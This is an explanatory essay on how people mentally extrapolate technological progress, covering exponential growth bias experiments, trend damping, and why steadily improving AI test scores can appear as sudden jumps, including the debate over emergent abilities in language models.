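# How People Picture the Course of Technological Progress, and Whether They Misjudge AI

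## What it means to have a shape of progress in mind

An intuitive model of progress is a person's idea, often unspoken, of how a technology's performance changes over time. Anyone who forecasts a technology has to decide how its past improvement will continue. Some people expect the same gain every year. Others expect the gains to grow, to shrink as the technology nears some limit, or to stay small until a sudden jump. Two people can agree on every figure in the record of a computer's improvement and still expect very different futures, because they extend the record differently.

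Researchers have fitted different shapes to the same well-known record of AI progress. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, rates them by their time horizon, which is the length of task a system can complete with a stated success rate. Task length is measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) puts the horizon of OpenAI's language model GPT-4, released in March 2023, at four minutes for a success rate of 50%. METR's researchers found that the horizon of the leading models had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and they extended that trend into the future. In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) took fifteen leading models from the same data and fitted curves that flatten out. Their main projection stays close to METR's until about July 2026, then levels off while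 METR's climbs ever faster. They wrote that the data alone could not rule out either projection. Alexander (2026), in *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, has since used their forecast as his prime example of a levelling-off predicted too early, based on the time horizon of the next model.

### Intuitive and explicit models

Both sides in that dispute wrote their curves as equations. Most people with expectations about AI have never done so, but they are still using a model, as Epstein argued in *Why Model?* (2008). Their model is implicit, which means its assumptions are hidden and nobody has checked whether they fit together or fit the data. When a forecasting model is explicit, its assumptions are stated, so other people can reproduce the forecast, change one assumption to see how much depends on it, and compare the result with past cases.

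In *Modeling Progress in AI*, Brundage (2015) complained that people debating AI relied on different implicit models of progress and seldom specified them well enough for anyone to test or extrapolate them. These debates were about mass unemployment or an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems rapidly become more intelligent. He also noted, citing an earlier review of AI predictions, that predictions based on a model had generally done better than those based on intuition.

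A model can be wrong even when it is written down, as the two readings of METR's data show. A person's unwritten model may be good, but it is usually incomplete. Someone may feel sure that computers "keep getting twice as good" and have no view on when that would stop. Someone else may have no curve in mind until a researcher asks for a number, and may then make one up. So it is a hypothesis that a person has a particular shape in mind, and a single forecast is weak evidence for it.

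### The shapes

In the formulas below, y stands for performance and t for the number of periods since the start.

A quantity grows linearly if it increases by the same amount each period. After t periods it is y = a + b·t, where a is the starting level and b is the gain per period. It grows exponentially if it increases by the same percentage each period, so that y = a·g^t, where g is the factor by which y multiplies each period. The quantity doubles every period if g is 2 and every seven periods or a little more if g is 1.1, however large it has become.

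The S-curve, also called a sigmoid or logistic curve, has a ceiling. Its formula is y = K / (1 + e^(−r·(t − m))), where K is the ceiling, r sets the steepness, m is the date of the midpoint and e is a constant, about 2.718. Far below the ceiling, the curve is almost exponential. At the midpoint, y is half of K and growth is fastest; after that, the gains per period shrink. *S-Curves for Trend Forecasting* traces the shape to a feedback loop that speeds growth up and a constraint that slows it down. In an epidemic, for example, each new patient infects others, so cases multiply until few people remain to catch the disease.

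If the constraint goes away, growth can start again. In Alexander's example, the airspeed record, three or four generations of aircraft technology each improved, reached their limits and gave way to the next, until the record stopped rising at about 3,500 km/h. A person can therefore believe in an S-curve for each technology and still expect the field to keep improving for a long time. Ge and colleagues proved a version of this for several S-curves multiplied together. If their midpoints are staggered, the product grows roughly exponentially until the last midpoint has passed, though the growth rate falls as each curve levels off.

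A step change is a jump from one level to another with no intermediate stage, so y = a before some date T and y = c from T onwards. A thresholded S-curve also begins with almost no visible progress, but once some condition is met, it rises through the intermediate levels along an S-curve.

The threshold can lie in the technology itself, when nothing works until a particular part is in place. Multiplication gives a simple picture of this. If performance is the quality of part A times the quality of part B, then years of work on A will show no result while B stands at zero. (The model that Ge and colleagues fitted to AI is milder. It multiplies a language model's basic ability by a term for its trained reasoning, and a system without the reasoning keeps its basic ability.)

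The threshold can also lie in the measurement. Suppose a machine's skill starts at 10 points and rises by 10 each year, and the only published result is whether it passes a yearly exam with a pass mark of 50. The machine fails four times and then passes. An observer who sees only the results will report a jump, although the skill rose by the same amount every year.

### One record, four forecasts

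Suppose an index of a computer's performance is 10 in year 0 and 20 in year 1, and four people see only these two figures.

| Shape in mind | Formula | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 10 + 10·t | 30 | 40 | 50 |
| Exponential | 10·2^t | 40 | 80 | 160 |
| Logistic, ceiling of 100 | 100 / (1 + 9·(4/9)^t) | 36 | 56 | 74 |
| Step change | 20 until a jump at an unknown date | 20 | 20 | 20, if the jump has not come |

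On a logistic curve, the ratio of ground covered to ground left grows by the same factor each year. In the logistic row, that ratio is 10 to 90 in year 0 and 20 to 80 in year 1, so the factor is 2.25. The ratio is therefore 36 to 64 in year 2, about 56 to 44 in year 3, and about 74 to 26 in year 4.

In year 2, the three forecasts of gradual growth are within ten points of one another. A reading in the mid-thirties would be evidence against the step change but would do little to distinguish between the other three, especially if the index is noisy. By year 4, the exponential forecast is more than three times the linear one. So asking people about the near future is a poor way to learn which curve they have in mind.

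Two figures are enough to determine the straight line and the exponential, but the S-curve also requires an assumption about the ceiling. Raising the ceiling from 100 to 1,000 changes the logistic forecasts to about 40, 77 and 144, close to those of the person who expects doubling. Two people who both say "S-curve" can therefore be 70 points apart in year 4, while the one with the higher ceiling is only 16 points away from somebody who says "exponential". The step forecast depends even more on outside assumptions, because nothing in the record indicates when the jump will happen or how high it will be.

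One shape also doesn't always imply higher expectations than another. The logistic forecast with a ceiling of 100 is above the linear one for years, but the linear forecast reaches 100 in year 9 and keeps rising, while the logistic forecast never quite reaches 100.

### Lay people, experts and superforecasters

Studies of AI forecasts often compare three groups, two of which are lay people and experts. Lay people have no professional knowledge of AI or forecasting, while experts have professional knowledge of AI, which researchers define broadly. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) included 339 experts: 76 computer scientists, 76 people in the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 specialists in AI policy. Fewer than half were computer scientists or worked in the industry, and an economist may be an authority on automation without knowing much about how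 a language model works.

A superforecaster is someone who has made unusually accurate forecasts in scored tournaments, and is usually not an AI specialist. The label comes from a tournament sponsored by the US intelligence community, in which researchers picked out the top 2% of forecasters each year. In *Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions*, Mellers and colleagues (2015) found that the top performers stayed accurate over hundreds of geopolitical questions, two years in a row, even though some of their initial accuracy was probably luck and would be expected to fade. Their skill may not carry over to forecasts about AI in 2040.

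Murphy and colleagues also surveyed 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public. Most of the public group had been especially active in earlier studies, and the researchers weighted the group's answers to match the US population. Members of this group spent a median of 29 minutes on each survey, so their answers are probably more considered than those in an ordinary opinion poll.

In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, Dan Mayland, a superforecaster and co-author of the panel study, explained how he estimated the share of US ride-hailing trips that driverless cars would provide. He had an S-curve in mind and thought the technology was just entering the steep part. To get numbers, he doubled the share every year, from 0.27% at the end of 2024 to 2.2% in 2027 and 17.3% in 2030. This is consistent with an S-curve,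 which is nearly exponential when far below its ceiling, but a reader who saw only the two forecasts would have thought he believed in exponential growth. The median expert expected 7.3% for 2027. Mayland guessed that he had given more weight than the experts had to regulation and other physical barriers, which is a disagreement more about adoption than about what the cars can do.

The panel's forecasts also provide a real parallel to the index example. In April 2026, the longest time horizon on METR's tests, at an 80% success rate, was 1.5 hours. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the three groups nearly agreed on the figure for the end of the year, with medians of 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public. But they disagreed about when the horizon would reach eight hours, with median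 dates of 2030 for experts, 2028 for superforecasters and 2037 for the public.

The public's two answers are odd together. If the horizon rose from 1.5 to 3 hours in about eight months and kept rising at that rate, it would reach eight hours in 2029. Taken at face value, the answers imply that the median member of the public expects progress to slow sharply after 2026. But these are group medians on two separate questions, and perhaps few individuals have in mind the curve that joins them. Some may have picked a distant year simply because "eight hours of expert work" sounded like a distant milestone.

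### Four sources of error

Suppose the index in the example doubles every year and reaches 160 in year 4, but somebody forecast far less. Four mistakes could have caused the low forecast, and they need different remedies.

A person whose idea of the curve is sound may still be wrong about the present, and so start from the wrong point. Someone who last looked in year 0, and believes in year 1 that the index is still 10, will arrive at 80 after correctly doubling it three times. In *Thinking about doing*, a study of how people imagine learning a new skill, participants predicted performance on an unfamiliar game of hand-eye coordination. They correctly expected quick early gains followed by a levelling-off, but overestimated how well beginners would start out.

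Researchers can limit this error by telling people the current figure, as Murphy and colleagues did where they had one, though that figure may later be revised. Their respondents saw an estimate that generative AI assisted 2% of US work hours in late 2024. The economists who produced that estimate later revised it to a range with a midpoint of 4.1%. The median expert's forecast of 18% for 2030 is nine times the original estimate and a little over four times the new midpoint.

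Someone who knows the present level can still extend it along the wrong curve. The best-documented error of this kind is exponential growth bias, the tendency to underestimate how large a quantity becomes when it grows by a constant percentage. It would lower our forecaster's estimate from 160 towards 50. Forecasters can also go wrong with a more sophisticated curve. Alexander describes official projections that, year after year, showed the growth of solar power levelling off, while the actual growth continued. Those forecasters were right that growth must end some day, but they expected it to end too early.

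Someone who misreads the scale can easily seem to have misjudged the trend. If our forecaster takes the index for a percentage, 160 looks impossible and anything above 90 looks close to the maximum. Many AI tests do report the percentage of questions a system gets right, and such a score has to flatten near 100 however much the underlying ability grows. Ge and colleagues note that METR introduced the time horizon for this reason, since a measure with an upper limit cannot show whether growth is exponential. The time horizon can also be misread. A three-hour horizon refers to tasks that take a skilled person three hours, not to how long the machine works. The machine also doesn't succeed at such tasks every time. METR reports horizons for success rates of both 50% and 80%, and anyone who compares a 50% horizon with an 80% horizon will see a jump or a drop that never happened.

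Finally, a person may follow the arithmetic to 160 and still refuse to accept what it implies. In *Unaware or Unaccepting*, Meikle (2018) distinguished this unwillingness from not knowing what AI can already do and from underestimating its growth. He predicted that people would discount rapid progress when it pointed to mass unemployment or to machines that surpass human beings, because people tend to reach the conclusions they prefer. Disbelief alone does not prove this motive, since nothing grows forever and an absurd result is a fair reason to doubt the doubling. Meikle therefore tested in one study whether people reject the unwelcome implications of exponential growth while accepting the welcome ones. If they do, their view of the growth curve cannot explain the difference.

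## How people extend a growing curve

Psychologists began measuring exponential growth bias in the 1970s, decades before anyone polled the public about AI. Nearly all of their experiments concern other subjects, such as pollution, savings or epidemics. The experiments show how people extend a curve when they have little other information.

Wagenaar and Sagaria published the first of these experiments in 1975. Their participants saw five successive values of a growing quantity, such as 3, 7, 20, 55 and 148, and continued the series by intuition. Before rounding, each value is about 2.7 times the previous one. Teichman and Zamir (2022) report that 90% of the participants estimated less than half the correct value, and two-thirds estimated less than a tenth.

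### Reading the growth rate off the data

To continue a series, a person must work out its rule and apply it the right number of times. Wagenaar and Timmers (1978), in *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data points*, argued that people mostly go wrong in working out the rule. When participants in the earlier experiments extended a series one year at a time, they multiplied by the same factor at every step, as exponential growth requires. But the factor was far too small, typically reflecting less than a fifth of the exponent. For the series above, a fifth of the exponent means multiplying by about 1.2 a year instead of 2.7. These people apparently pictured exponential growth, but with a doubling time at least five times too long.

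Wagenaar and Timmers tested whether seeing more data points helps people extend a growing curve. Their subjects were 128 psychology students in Leiden, who first read that pollution, inflation and energy consumption tend to grow. For each problem, the students saw three, five or seven values and had 20 seconds to write down the value the process would reach some years later if it went on "uninhibited". All the groups saw the same curves over the same range, so only the number and spacing of the points differed.

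The psychologist G. V. Jones had predicted that extra points would raise the forecasts. He thought people fit the simplest polynomial (a formula built from multiples of x, x², x³ and so on) that passes through the data. More points require higher powers, which climb faster. For one of the curves, the correct continuation was about 8,100. The last column below is calculated from the equations that Wagenaar and Timmers fitted to the students' answers.

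| Values shown | Simplest polynomial | Typical answer |
|---|---|---|
| 3, 20, 148 | 737 | about 780 |
| 3, 7, 20, 55, 148 | 2,625 | about 440 |
| 3, 5, 10, 20, 39, 76, 148 | 4,035 | about 320 |

Extra points made the forecasts worse. Wagenaar and Timmers had expected this because they believed that people judge growth from the first few differences in a series, and extra points make those differences smaller. A series that starts 3, 20 has a first step of 17, but if points are added so that it starts 3, 5, the first step is only 2. They had already seen the same effect in experiments without numbers, including some on duckweed spreading over a pond, published in 1979. According to their fitted equations, the students who saw three points were no more sensitive to the growth rate than the others, but were more willing to write down a large number.

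Timmers and Wagenaar (1977), in *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth*, found that people extended exponential series better from tables than from graphs, and did much better with falling series than with rising ones. Inverting a rising series makes it a falling one, for instance by giving land per person instead of people per square kilometre. A falling exponential has its largest steps at the start, where people seem to look.

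A more recent study, *Analyzing the misperception of exponential growth in graphs* (Ciccione, Sablé-Meyer and Dehaene, 2022), asked 521 people to extend scatterplots by pointing or by giving a number. They extended straight lines accurately and with little bias. When the points were noisy, they underestimated exponentials, as if they had taken the curve for a quadratic, whose gains increase by the same amount each period. In *Anticipating trajectories of exponential growth*, an experiment with 122 people during the COVID-19 pandemic, errors were worst on graphs with an ordinary linear scale and at an advanced stage of the growth. The same person may therefore read a curve fairly well early on but badly later.

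### Two formulas for the bias

Economists took up the subject because compound interest is exponential growth, and they wanted a single number for how biased a person is. Stango and Zinman (2009), in *Exponential Growth Bias and Household Finance*, define the bias as a tendency to "linearize" exponential functions when assessing them intuitively. The formula that goes with their work shrinks the exponent. If a quantity starts at y₀ and grows at a rate i per period, a biased person expects it to reach

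y₀ · (1 + i)^((1 − θ)·t)

after t periods. An unbiased person has a θ of 0. As Schonger and Sele (2021), in *Intuition and exponential growth*, point out, this is a special case of the model that Wagenaar and Sagaria had used, which also multiplies the answer by a constant.

Levy and Tasoff (2016), in *Exponential-Growth Bias and Lifecycle Consumption*, mix compound and simple growth instead. Their biased person expects

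y₀ · [(1 + α·i)^t + (1 − α)·i·t].

Here α measures accuracy, so 1 means a correct view and 0 means a straight line. Levy and Tasoff explain the values in between by imagining a saver who takes part of each interest payment out of the bank and puts it under the mattress, where it earns no interest.

The index from the previous section starts at 10 and doubles every year, so i is 1. With an α of 0.5, the forecast for year 4 is 10 · [1.5⁴ + 0.5 · 4], or about 71.

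| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual value | 20 | 40 | 80 | 160 |
| Mixed growth, α = 0.5 | 20 | 33 | 49 | 71 |
| Mixed growth, α = 0 | 20 | 30 | 40 | 50 |
| Shrunken exponent, θ = 0.5 | 14 | 20 | 28 | 40 |
| Shrunken exponent, θ = 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

In the mixed model, every forecast for year 4 lies between the linear 50 and the true 160. In the shrunken-exponent model, the forecast can fall below the linear one, as it does at a θ of 0.5, and a completely biased person expects no growth. Although the bias is described as linearising, no value of θ produces a straight upward line. A θ of about 0.42 gives 50 in year 4, but it gives 15 in year 1, where a linear forecaster expects 20.

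Levy and Tasoff used this difference to test the formulas. After one period nothing has compounded yet, so their model predicts no error, while the shrunken exponent predicts an answer that is too low. They asked what $100 becomes after one period at 4%, and about three-quarters of the participants correctly answered $104. (Another 4% gave only the interest, $4.)

They also asked about shrinking assets. Suppose $100 loses 10% in each of five periods. The correct answer is $59, because each loss is taken from a smaller sum, but someone who subtracts $10 every time expects $50. Someone who used too small an exponent would instead answer above $59. On these questions, twice as many participants underestimated the value as overestimated it. So when people know the growth rate, neglect of compounding describes their answers better than the use of a rate that is too slow throughout.

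That seems to contradict Wagenaar and Timmers, whose participants kept multiplying by a factor. But Levy and Tasoff stated the interest rate, while Wagenaar's participants had to infer the growth rate from a row of numbers. A person could easily read the row of numbers as a slow exponential and still calculate simple interest when given a rate. Cordes, Foltice and Langer (2019), in *Misperception of Exponential Growth*, also separate arithmetical errors from conceptual ones. They found that how much people would pay for help with the arithmetic had little to do with how much it would help them.

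Under either formula, a person's degree of bias varies with the kind of growth. In March 2020, Schonger and Sele told Swiss university students, mostly from fields such as law, medicine and architecture, that a country had 974 cases of an infectious disease. One group of 116 was told the daily growth rate and estimated the number of cases after 30 days. At 9% a day, the median answer was 5,000, while the correct figure was about 12,900. At 26% a day, the median answer was 15,000, while the correct figure was about a million.

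Simple growth would have given about 3,600 and 8,600, so the typical student did expect some compounding. The mixed model reproduces the two medians with an α of about 0.5 for the slower epidemic and 0.3 for the faster one. The shrunken-exponent model does so with a θ of about 0.37 and 0.61, respectively. In both models the measured bias gets worse as growth speeds up, so a figure measured on savings accounts may not apply to computers.

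The students did even worse at comparing the two epidemics. Their median estimate of how many cases the country would avoid by cutting the growth rate from 26% to 9% was 8,600, but the correct answer was about 986,000. They were also aware that people tend to underestimate this kind of growth. Of those who learned the growth rate, 83% thought that most other participants' answers to the faster-growth question were too low.

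Levy and Tasoff note that the choice of time unit also matters. When growth is stated over a shorter period, someone who ignores compounding underestimates it by more. For example, METR's seven-month doubling time for AI systems' time horizons is equivalent to growth of about 10.4% a month, and over 28 months the horizon would grow to 16 times its starting length. Someone who ignores compounding entirely would expect it to grow to five times that length after hearing the doubling time, but to less than four times after hearing the monthly rate.

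### How common the bias is

Levy and Tasoff estimated α for 561 members of a panel recruited to represent US households. In a typical question, one asset started at $100 and grew by 10% each period, and participants had to say how much a second asset, which did not grow, would need to be worth to match it after 20 periods. The correct answer is $673, while adding $10 each period gives $300. Participants had a week to answer, could use a calculator or ask a friend, and earned up to 80 cents for each accurate answer.

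A third of the participants had an α of zero, meaning they answered as if there were no compounding. Only 4% were almost exactly right. The paper gives the median α as 0.53 in one place and 0.6 in another. In the index example, those values correspond to forecasts of about 74 and 82 for year 4, roughly half the true value. After these questions, the researchers gave some participants a graph of $100 growing at the relevant interest rates, but it made no difference to their answers.

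In *Predicting Retirement Savings Using Survey Measures of Exponential-Growth Bias and Present Bias* (2018), Goda, Levy and colleagues repeated the measurement with five questions and 2,315 US adults. They classed 32% as linear, 39% as between linear and accurate, 20% as accurate, and 9% as overestimating exponential growth. The accurate group is larger than in the earlier sample partly because the researchers used a wider range for it, an α of about 0.95 to 1.05. In both samples, "people think linearly" describes only the roughly one third who answered as if growth were linear. A larger group allowed for some compounding, but too little.

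The two studies disagree about education. Levy and Tasoff found no correlation between α and education, age, race or sex. Goda and colleagues, who studied four times as many people, found that accuracy rose with education and with scores on a short reasoning test. But together, all the personal characteristics they examined explained only about 8% of the variation in α. More schooling probably helps a little, but knowing someone's education doesn't help much in predicting how they will extend a curve. The 67 participants who could earn up to $75, five times as much as the rest, were not significantly more accurate on average.

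These scores also correlate with behaviour outside the survey. Stango and Zinman found that more biased households borrow more and save less. In Levy and Tasoff's sample, a fully accurate person had 55% to 90% more savings than an otherwise similar person with full bias. These correlations don't prove that the bias caused the difference, but they make it less likely that the questions measure only impatience with a survey.

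### Why straight lines come first

Psychologists who study function learning ask how people learn a relation between two quantities from examples. In an influential 1997 experiment by DeLosh, Busemeyer and McDaniel, participants saw one magnitude, guessed a second that depended on it, and then learned the right answer. After many such trials within a limited range, they had to guess outside that range without feedback. The researchers proposed that people make these guesses by recalling the nearest example they know and extending the slope between it and its neighbours. On this account, a person can learn a curve well inside the familiar range and still extend it as a straight line outside that range.

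Kalish, Griffiths and Lewandowsky (2007) studied the expectations that learners bring to a task. They trained one person on a set of points, trained the next person on the first person's guesses, and continued this way to form a chain. Some chains started from a rising line, others from a falling line, a U-shaped curve or random points. Most ended on a rising straight line, whatever the starting point. A small preference for such lines in each learner is enough to produce this result, because its effect accumulates along the chain.

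People can learn and extend curves, however. Lucas and colleagues (2015) modelled learners as weighing many possible functions at once, favouring rising lines at first and moving to more complicated shapes when simpler ones fit the points poorly. Schulz and colleagues (2017) found that people favour continuations built from simple parts, such as a steady rise with a regular wave on top. In both accounts, people start by assuming a straight line and abandon it given enough evidence. A few noisy points from the early part of an exponential provide very little such evidence, because a line fits them almost as well as the exponential does.

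People can picture even past growth as a straight line. In March 2020, Lammers, Crusius and Gast asked people to estimate the number of coronavirus cases on each of the previous five days (*Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing*, 2020). On average, the estimates rose in a nearly straight line. They were too high for the first three days and too low for the last two, and they understated the growth over the period by about 46%.

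Extending a curve along its latest slope may forecast better than people expect one year ahead, but it falls far short over several years. Suppose someone has seen the index go from 10 to 20, 40 and 80, and adds the latest gain of 40. The forecast for the next year is 120, a quarter below the true 160. A year later the same person adds 80 to 160 and expects 240, again a quarter too low. Because the forecasts keep rising and stay fairly close to the curve, the forecaster may never feel badly wrong. But four years on from 80, the straight line reaches 240, while doubling reaches 1,280.

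Explaining why people treat relations as linear, Dutt and Gonzalez cite evidence that simple linear models often predict better than expert judgment. One example predicts students' later professional success from their test scores, grades and letters of recommendation. This supports using linear models to weigh several pieces of evidence about a person. It is weaker support for using them to extend a trend over time, because an applicant's grades fall within a familiar range and the future values of a growing quantity do not.

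### Trend damping and its defence

Trend damping is the tendency to forecast less change than a continued trend would bring. On an accelerating curve, it looks the same as exponential growth bias, since both make the forecast too low. But on a straight rising line, where there is no compounding to neglect, someone who damps the trend will still forecast below the line. On a falling series, damping makes the forecast too high, whereas the people who neglected compounding in Levy and Tasoff's questions about shrinking assets answered too low.

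Harvey and Reimers (2013) set out three possible causes of damping. People might start from the latest value and adjust too little for the trend. They might drift towards the average of the trends they have seen in the same experiment. Or they might have learned from life that trends tend to weaken.

Their experiments counted against the first explanation. When trends were shallow or growth was already slowing, people forecast more change than the trend implied, which adjusting too little cannot produce. The other series in a session affected the forecasts, as the second explanation predicts. But people showed both patterns even when they saw only one series, so expectations they brought with them may also have played a part.

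The third explanation is a fairly strong defence of the habit. Most growth that looks exponential is the early part of an S-curve, so people who expect a steep rise to slow will often be right, even if they can't say what will slow it.

Knowledge of natural limits is less convincing as an excuse for the errors in the laboratory. Wagenaar and Timmers told their students to assume that the growth would continue uninhibited, and a savings account at a fixed rate doesn't grow more slowly as it gets larger. People may have carried over a habit learned elsewhere, but it gave the wrong answer in these tasks. Knowledge of natural limits also can't explain why seven points on a curve produced lower forecasts than three points on the same curve, since the limits of a process don't depend on how often somebody measures it. And an answer that matches simple interest to the dollar looks like a calculation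 that left out compounding, not a judgment about how the world works.

Whether damping helps with a real trend depends mainly on how far away the ceiling is. As a rough test, take the index that goes from 10 to 20 in its first year. Suppose one forecaster extends the straight line to 50 in year 4, and another keeps doubling to 160. If the index follows an S-curve with a ceiling of 100, it reaches 74, so the straight line misses by 24 points and the doubling by 86. If the ceiling is 1,000, the index reaches 144, and the straight line misses by 94 points and the doubling by only 16. The two forecasts do equally well when the ceiling is about 215, nearly eleven times the year 1 level. The straight line is more accurate if the ceiling is lower than that, and the doubling is the better guide if it is higher, though it will eventually overshoot.

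The effect of damping also depends on the length of the forecast. In year 2 the straight line and the doubling are only ten points apart, so even with a low ceiling, damping helps only later. With a distant ceiling, the error from damping grows every year.

The fact that all growth ends is little help to a forecaster, who needs to know when. In *all exponentials are eventually s curves*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, one participant grants that a growing quantity will have to stop growing at some point, "but we have no idea when". Another replies that people forget that growth ends so readily that they need reminding. Both have a point. People who habitually damp their forecasts are implicitly guessing the ceiling from other trends, and the guess can be good only if the new trend resembles those. Damping would have worked well for the airspeed record in its last years of growth, but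 it led official forecasters astray on solar power, which still had plenty of room to grow.

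## Why steady improvement can look like a sudden jump

The people in those experiments projected the growing quantity itself, whether it was duckweed or savings. Someone who follows AI mostly sees test scores rather than the underlying ability. Even when that ability improves steadily, a score can stay near zero for years, then rise sharply and level off.

### Ten steps in a row

Suppose a task takes ten steps, a system does each step correctly with probability p, and one mistake ruins the result. If the mistakes are independent, the chance of completing the task is p^10. Suppose also that the system's error rate per step halves every year.

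| Year | Error rate per step | p | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 0.60 | 0.6% |
| 1 | 20% | 0.80 | 11% |
| 2 | 10% | 0.90 | 35% |
| 3 | 5% | 0.95 | 60% |
| 4 | 2.5% | 0.975 | 78% |
| 5 | 1.25% | 0.9875 | 88% |

The score passes 90% when p reaches 0.99. It gains about 25 points in year 2 and again in year 3, although nothing unusual happens to the system in those years.

Longer tasks delay the rise. On 100-step tasks, a system that gets 95% of steps right completes 0.6% of the tasks. At 99% it completes 37%, and at 99.9% it completes 90%. The length of a test's tasks therefore affects when a system seems to "get good", which is one reason to measure time horizons as well as scores.

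Real systems can sometimes notice a mistake and try again, so the assumption behind p^10 does not always hold. If a system with a p of 0.80 could detect every failed step and retry it once, it would succeed at 96% of its steps, and the share of tasks it completed would rise from 11% to 66%, even though it would be no better at any single attempt. An observer who saw only the score would find it hard to tell whether the jump came from a new ability to check work or from two or three years of ordinary improvement.

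### Odds and log-odds

Most tests consist of many separate questions, and a percentage score on such a test is often easier to interpret when converted to odds, the ratio of right answers to wrong ones. A score of 20% means odds of 1 to 4. The log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is now the share of questions answered correctly.

| Score | Odds | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|
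| 1% | 1 to 99 | −4.6 |
| 2% | 1 to 49 | −3.9 |
| 4% | 1 to 24 | −3.2 |
| 10% | 1 to 9 | −2.2 |
| 20% | 1 to 4 | −1.4 |
| 50% | 1 to 1 | 0 |
| 80% | 4 to 1 | +1.4 |
| 98% | 49 to 1 | +3.9 |

Raising a score from 2% to 4% multiplies the odds by about 2.0, and raising it from 10% to 20% multiplies them by 2.25. In log-odds, the gains are 0.7 and 0.8. So the two increases can reflect nearly the same amount of progress, even though the first adds two percentage points and the second adds ten.

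This conversion suits a score that follows an S-curve with a ceiling of 100%, because the curve becomes a straight line in log-odds. (The odds were the ratio of ground covered to ground left in the first section's logistic forecast.) A test can produce that curve if most of its questions are of medium difficulty and a few are very easy or very hard. As a system's skill rises at a constant pace, it passes the few easy questions first, then the many medium ones, then the few hard ones.

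Guessing earns about 25% on a test with four choices per question, so that is the real floor. If some of the official answers are wrong, the real ceiling is below 100%. Luck also matters a lot near the floor, since a rise from 2% to 4% on a test of 100 questions is only two more right answers.

Two tests of visual puzzles, ARC-AGI-1 and its harder successor ARC-AGI-2, show how log-odds can help and how they can mislead. In each puzzle, the solver must infer a rule from a few examples of coloured grids. *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) gives results for the same models on both tests. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 model scored 21.2% on the easier test and 0.9% on the harder one, while OpenAI's o3 scored 53% and 3%. The gap between the models was 32 points on the easier test and two points on the harder one, but in log-odds it was 1.4 and 1.2. That agreement may be luck, because the test's designers generally treat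 anything below 5% as noise, and the smaller o3-mini also scored 3% on the harder test despite getting only 34.5% on the easier one.

### Thresholds that people set themselves

Some observers ignore scores and ask only whether a machine is good enough. Suppose a program saves an office one hour on each form it fills in, but a faulty form that nobody catches takes 20 hours to fix. Leaving the program unsupervised saves time overall only if it fails less than one time in twenty. A program that improves from a 60% success rate to 94% is still useless for this purpose, but at 96% it is suddenly worth having. If each form takes ten steps, the program reaches the threshold when its reliability per step is about 99.5%, and the last improvement before that point may be tiny.

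Another office, where a faulty form wastes only two hours, could start using the program at 50%. Use may therefore spread gradually across an economy even if people in every office remember the day the program "started working".

People may also ignore a machine until it beats the best human. A chess program that gained 50 rating points a year would need 36 years to climb from 1,000 points, roughly a casual player's level, to 2,800, about that of a world champion. Someone who first heard of the program when it won the title match would miss the 36 years of steady gains and see a sudden jump.

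The nearest experimental evidence for this habit comes from studies of how people read statistics. Researchers often call a result significant if its p-value, a measure of how surprising the data would be if there were no effect, is below 0.05. Results just above and just below that line are almost equally strong, but readers' confidence drops sharply once the p-value passes it. This is called the cliff effect. Helske, Helske and colleagues (2020), in *Can visualization alleviate dichotomous thinking?*, found that adding visual information to the usual display of a result's uncertainty could reduce this drop. However, statistics courses teach the 0.05 line, so this is only weak evidence about the thresholds people would set for a machine.

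### The dispute over emergent abilities

AI researchers have also disagreed about whether sudden jumps are real. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller models don't, so that it could not have been predicted by extrapolating from the smaller models' results. They ranked models by how much computation was used to train them. On simple two- and three-digit arithmetic, the scores of OpenAI's GPT-3 models stayed close to zero while training computation grew by several orders of magnitude, then rose sharply at about 2·10^22 operations.

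Another of their examples was a test of word meaning on which even the largest GPT-3 model did no better than chance. GPT-3's developers suggested that its design or training objective might be the cause. Google's PaLM later did better than chance using about eight times as much computation and no major change in design.

These jumps were measured against model size, not time. If developers build models of every intermediate size, even a sharp threshold in size may take a year or more to cross.

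Wei and colleagues recognized that a test that accepts only an exact answer can hide small gains that compound, as in the ten-step task, because it gives no credit for getting closer. On six of their tasks, the probability that models assigned to the correct text rose even among small models whose scores were flat. But they thought the scoring method didn't fully explain the jumps, because they had also found jumps on tasks where the model only had to choose a category.

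A year later, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, turned the objection into a general explanation. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) puts the mechanism in two lines. A hidden score z rises smoothly with a model's size s, for instance as

z = a·log s + b,

and the test reports 1 if z is above some threshold and 0 otherwise. This is the exam with a pass mark of 50 from the first section, with size in place of years. According to Quanta Magazine, Schaeffer and his co-authors rescored addition problems by how much of the sequence of digits was right, and found that larger models improved gradually and predictably. Schaeffer told Stanford HAI that the mirage existed only because of "the programmers' choice of metric".

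Later experiments showed that this was too sweeping. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tracked models' performance on two multiple-choice exams during training. It replaced the right-or-wrong score with two continuous measures: the probability a model gave to the correct choice and the size of its error across all the choices. Both still began to improve only after the model's general error in predicting text fell below a certain level.

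*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) examined another possibility, that chance in training decides which models acquire a skill. It compared models that differed only in the random numbers used to set up their training. The models' results on addition fell into two clusters, even when the researchers scored each answer by its worst-predicted piece, a continuous measure. Both sides may therefore be partly right. If larger models are gradually more likely to land in the better cluster, the average over many training runs will rise smoothly, even though any single model either has the skill or lacks it.

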